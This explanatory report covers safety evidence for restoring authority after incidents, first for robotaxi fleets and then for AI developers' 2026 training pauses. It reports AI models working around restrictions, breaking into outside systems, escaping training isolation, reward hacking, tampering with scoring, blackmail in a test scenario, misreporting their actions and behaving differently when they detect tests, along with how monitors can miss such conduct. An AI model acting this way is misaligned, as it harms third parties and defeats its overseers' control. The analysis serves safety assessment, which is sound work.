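Suppose θ is 90% and the fleet has driven 50,000 miles without an accident. In the worst case, a faulty vehicle has an accident about once every 69,500 miles, and the chance that the next 50,000 miles are safe is 97.4%. This worst-case chance is the same whenever the next stage is as long as the record so far, because it depends only on θ and the ratio of m to n. The fleet could therefore double its total mileage at every stage with a worst-case risk of 2.6% each time, and would reach 51 million miles after ten doublings.

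Before the first mile, the chance that the fleet will have a serious accident is at most 10%, however far it drives, because in this model only a faulty vehicle can have one.

Assuming a very low rate of serious accidents works almost as well as assuming none, and it is easier to believe. If a good vehicle has one serious accident per 100 million miles, the risk over the next 50,000 miles rises by about 0.05 percentage points. The model also shows why a company can make a short-term safety claim before testing reveals a fault as rare as Cruise's, since such a fault is just as unlikely to cause an accident in the next 50,000 miles.

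### Applying the model after a suspension

A suspension changes both numbers the assessor starts with. The failure showed that the old version wasn't free of dangerous faults, so θ must now describe the repaired version, based on the evidence for the repair. The count n also returns to zero, unless the company can justify carrying over some confidence from the old version, as in the 2022 model of a changed vehicle.

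A vehicle that has driven no miles since its repair has a worst-case risk of 1 − θ, however short the next stage is, because it might crash immediately. This is a good reason to begin with a safety driver. The supervised miles count towards n only if the company treats every takeover that prevented an accident as an accident.

Suppose the repaired vehicle then completes 50,000 supervised miles without an accident or such a takeover. The table gives the worst-case chance of a serious accident in the first driverless stage.

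| Length of the driverless stage | If θ is 90% | If θ is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 miles | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 12,500 miles | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| 50,000 miles | 2.6% | 17% |
| 500,000 miles | 7.3% | 40% |

Earlier work on replaced systems suggested 50% as a cautious confidence that a bug fix did no harm. At that level, a 5,000-mile stage carries the same risk as a 50,000-mile stage at 90% confidence. A company with weak evidence for its repair can therefore still resume service, but on a much smaller scale. An accident during any stage again disproves the assumption that the vehicle is fault-free, and the company then needs another repair and a new argument for θ.

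Unlike bootstrapping, which limits how many more miles a fleet may drive, California's mileage requirements only set a minimum for miles already driven. A company that has completed its 50,000 driverless miles can apply for deployment and, if the DMV approves, may then drive ten times as far in a few weeks. The DMV could use its new power over fleet size to impose a limit and raise it each time the fleet completes a stage.

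The formula also requires that q stay the same. A new city, winter weather or a software update could raise it, and so could removing the safety driver, if the driver had been helping in ways nobody recorded. A company that updates its cars every few weeks can keep the software fixed during a stage, or keep the expansion small enough that the result depends mostly on θ.

### Who bears the risk

One objection is that the company exposes other people to danger while it gathers its evidence. Unlike passengers, who can decline to ride in a robotaxi, pedestrians can't choose which cars use the street. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test that killed her, and the company that stood to gain from the testing had decided how much risk was acceptable. A safety driver reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since the car that hit Herzberg had one.

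Bishop and colleagues propose that, before the cars go out, an assessor should have to show only that the early phase is unlikely to cause any accident, because the fleet is small and the phase is short. Proving in advance that an automated car is as safe as a good human driver would take far more driving than any test fleet can do. Each expansion then has to wait for evidence from the previous phase. Companies already start small and hope to avoid accidents, but a formula shows how much confidence their safe miles justify and discourages them from expanding too fast.

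This reply is good if the initial confidence is high enough, but 90% is too low. At the average US rate, 50,000 miles of human driving carry about a 0.06% chance of a death. If the accidents are fatal, a worst-case risk of 2.6% is about 40 times higher. For the worst case over a 50,000-mile stage to match the human figure after 50,000 clean miles, the assessor would need an initial confidence, θ, of about 99.75%. Shorter stages limit the total harm before the next review, but they don't make each mile safer.

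The comparison is harsh because the worst case assumes the most unfavourable accident rate, and the real risk may be far lower. Still, a regulator who accepts the argument should ask where θ came from before asking how many miles the company has driven. After a suspension, the company also has to explain why its previous estimate was wrong. Cruise was presumably confident in its cars before October 2023, and its own engineers would have supplied most of the evidence.

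## How AI developers have restored access after incidents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew authority from some of their models after incidents, then gave most of it back. Often this was permission to train or test a model, which comes long before any customer uses it. Both companies described the safeguards they had added and how they had tested them, but neither published a number of clean runs that a model had to complete to regain authority. These cases therefore resemble the 737 MAX's return to service more than the payment agent's probation.

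| What the company withdrew | What it changed | What came back | How it used earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-running model | New tests, further training, a monitor for whole sessions | Limited internal use | Replayed past failures |
| OpenAI's frontier training, July and August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Training in stages, with the largest run on 28 August | Built a test from the incident |
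| OpenAI's frontier training, September | No internet access, repairs to newly found weaknesses | Training and internal use on 1 October | Continued a review of past activity |
| Anthropic's security tests and riskier training environments | Automatic blocking, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers | The tests and most of the training | Searched recent logs for escapes |

### OpenAI's long-running model

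OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, and sometimes found one. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, but the company noticed it during limited internal use and paused access.

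OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together get around a rule.

Before restoring access, engineers rebuilt a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it timed out, so an assessor would record it as a failure if they were counting bad decisions but not if they were counting harm.

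Replaying a small set of situations can show that safeguards help, but not that they rarely fail. If the set had contained 20 situations and the safeguards had worked in all of them, OpenAI could have been 95% confident only that they fail in fewer than about 14% of such situations. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect.

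OpenAI restored only limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. That record can't have justified the decision, because it came afterward. It also can't be used to estimate the failure probability without the number of sessions.

### OpenAI's training pauses

A model can do harm before it is released. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, often with real software tools, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

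According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

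The new rules required monitoring of all RL training and testing with tools for models above a certain capability level. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

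OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The smaller runs done before the restart were a kind of probation, although OpenAI published no pass mark for them. They could only partly represent the large run, because more training can produce a more capable model that fails in new ways.

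The August changes didn't close every gap. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after they stopped.

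The main condition for resuming training was that frontier models would train without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI intends to keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of the training environment. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, so OpenAI patched the software and tightened the network.

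For a rare failure, this works much better than waiting for a month without incidents, because the agents can attempt many escapes in a short time. But a future model may find a route that today's agents missed. OpenAI concluded only that the agents had found no internet route that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use.

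In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. The FAA, by contrast, made every compliance decision on the 737 MAX's repairs itself.

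### Anthropic's tests and training environments

Anthropic paused some of its work over the summer after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in several security tests. In the three cases it disclosed in July, an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its riskier RL environments (sets of tasks with a method of scoring them) for several weeks.

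Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to check that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to try to escape. It then resumed both kinds of security test. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had also resumed, while some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

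Anthropic came closest to citing an earlier record. It ran automated monitors over the logs of recent internal tests and found no model that had broken through the boundary of its isolated environment to reach outside systems. This finding covers only one kind of failure and depends on how well the monitors detect it. The search did find models using mistakes in how staff had configured the environments.

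Anthropic had done two other restarts earlier that year. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run. This was a full restart, but an environment regained access through a review of its contents rather than a run of clean results. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use.

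In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, and restored a copy of the model saved three days earlier. It then changed the environments to keep the model from relearning the behaviour. Restoring a saved copy is close to replacing a broken receiver with an approved one. If a payment agent starts making errors after fine-tuning, its owner can return to the previous version, whose record still applies. The owner should check that the old version doesn't make the same errors.

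Anthropic also tested one suspected cause of the incidents, cheating during training, by reintroducing it. It trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe. The result supports the view that rewarding cheating can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't establish what caused the real incidents, and Anthropic doesn't consider cheating in training the only cause.

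In a follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it added tests for the behaviour. Clean results from the older checks should therefore count for less when the company assesses a repaired model.

### Evidence for training, testing, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how well the model will behave. The model's own behaviour matters more as its access widens, since an agent can't do practical work on someone's computer while fully isolated.

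Restoring one kind of access therefore doesn't justify restoring another:

- **Training** needs evidence that the environment is sealed, that monitors work, and that the tasks don't reward bad behaviour.
- **Testing** needs similar evidence, often for a model whose usual safeguards are switched off so that testers can measure what it is capable of. A good record with customers doesn't apply to that configuration.
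- **Internal use** needs evidence about long sessions with real files and tools, and a person or monitor who can stop the work.
- **Public release** also needs evidence that strangers can't easily misuse the model.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Attackers choose their own requests and can try again, so the remaining 8.5% isn't an estimate of how often misuse would succeed. At first, OpenAI also limited the most advanced security functions to a small group of testers.

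OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. It was worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects. The company said the decision to scrap the release was separate from the September training pause.

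GPT-6.1 Astra never had public authority, so its case is a failed first probation rather than a demotion. OpenAI gave it no credit for its predecessor's release, which is reasonable when tests show that the newer model behaves worse. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later versions, and each will need its own evidence. In November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

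### Whether a clean record played any part

Judging by the published accounts, developers restored access because they had added safeguards, not because a model had completed a set number of clean tasks. In all four restorations, the company linked the return to particular repairs or controls. The companies also wanted evidence of good behaviour, but they got it from replays, smaller training runs and deliberate attacks. They may also have used numerical thresholds that they didn't publish.

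Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended this approach. She argued that slowing development should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. A delay alone does not show that a repair worked, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company described this decision as independent of any safety incidents.

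A clean count would also be a poor test of a training run. Training keeps changing the model's weights, so the count wouldn't measure the failure probability of a single fixed system. And if the failure is a break-in at another company, a developer shouldn't wait for more break-ins to learn how often they happen.

The drawback is that a second failure doesn't automatically make the next restart harder. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, had another escape about three weeks later, and then resumed after a shorter pause than the two-week one in the summer. The new terms were stricter, and a configuration error may be quick to find. Still, the September escape was evidence about how well OpenAI judges its own repairs, as well as about one setting. A reviewer should have asked for more proof the second time, even if the engineers fixed the immediate cause within a day.

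### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal procedure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument of the kind California now requires for automated vehicles. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

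卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the procedure would work:

1. The training team writes a case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. Another colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
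4. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, the company begins to pause every affected run.

A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. In August, OpenAI had relied on staff to pause the work.

This procedure could serve as a restart rule. A run loses its authority when part of the argument fails, and regains it once the team has repaired the argument and the reviewers have accepted it. The team can keep any evidence the failure doesn't affect. For example, a gap in the network undermines any claim that relied on the model being offline, but a careful review of the training tasks still counts. Change impact analysis for aircraft software works in much the same way.

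The reviewers would also need to look for any single cause that could defeat both the containment and the monitoring, as with the payment agent and its permission rule. The weakness that could have hidden agents' actions from OpenAI's monitors is a good reason to take that risk seriously.

OpenAI's proposal covers only RL training, not internal or public use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The people with vetoes work for the company that wants the run to continue, although OpenAI says that auditors should have enough access to check the case. A month without incidents could be part of that case, but the guidelines, as described in published accounts, don't specify how much it should count.

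In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar check across the industry. According to InfoCom, companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this. These thresholds govern how capable a model may become, so they don't by themselves determine when a model that has failed can return.

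### Autonomy certificates and similar schemes

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They suggest that a third party could issue a certificate stating the highest level at which a particular agent may work in a particular environment. Demoting the payment agent would lower its limit from observer, where a person can only watch it or stop it, to a level where a person has to approve or send each payment.

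A certificate tied to the agent's model, prompts and tools would need reassessment after most repairs. An assessor who sees only the certificate's maximum level, such as "approver", also can't tell an agent that has made ten payments from one that failed on its 3,000th. The certificate would be more useful with the operating record attached, including failures from earlier versions.

Of the schemes described earlier, Weber and Taneja's requires a full restart. The demotion rules in HAIF and in the design for network agents leave the owner to decide how much weight to give an agent's earlier successes and failures when it reapplies. All of these are proposals, and they are better evidence of what their designers want than of what keeps a restored agent safe.

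### Models that recognise a test

Probation is informative only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. Unlike a reactor's shutdown software, which works the same whether or not an inspector is present, a language model might behave differently during probation because its output depends on everything in its input, including signs that it is being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 an artificial scenario in which it could blackmail someone. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

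The second result doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs in which the model expressed different beliefs may also have differed in other ways. By late 2026, the models in both studies were well behind the best ones. Newer models may be better at spotting tests, but the figures can't show how much better.

If the payment agent recognises 80% of its probationary payments as tests and makes no errors on those, only about 920 of the 4,603 clean payments are evidence of its ordinary error rate. That is enough for 99% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 200, but the company wanted 1 in 1,000.

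If the agent might be able to tell throughout that it is on probation, extending the probation doesn't help. Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent will make no errors during probation and then get 1 payment in 100 wrong. Clean payments can't reduce that 2%, because such an agent would also produce them. The company therefore can't reach 99% confidence from the probation alone.

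OpenAI's tests of Astra have the same problem. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI treats this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be, but a model that recognised the simulation as a test would also have left those systems alone.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in its own incidents. Testers had told the models that their environments were simulated, and the models may have explained away signs that they had reached the real internet. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the model discovers a connection.

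OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. They also recommend that automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its thoughts. Reading that reasoning can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, but a model can act on a suspicion it never writes down.

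The payment agent's owner can reduce the problem by using real payments for the probation and by continuing to check payments after the agent gets its authority back. The owner should choose which payments to check at random, and the agent should not be able to tell which ones they are. At 50 payments a day, checking 5% of them gives about 625 checks in 250 working days. If the agent had started making errors on 1 payment in 100, those checks would have about a 99.8% chance of including at least one error. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would be only about 46%.
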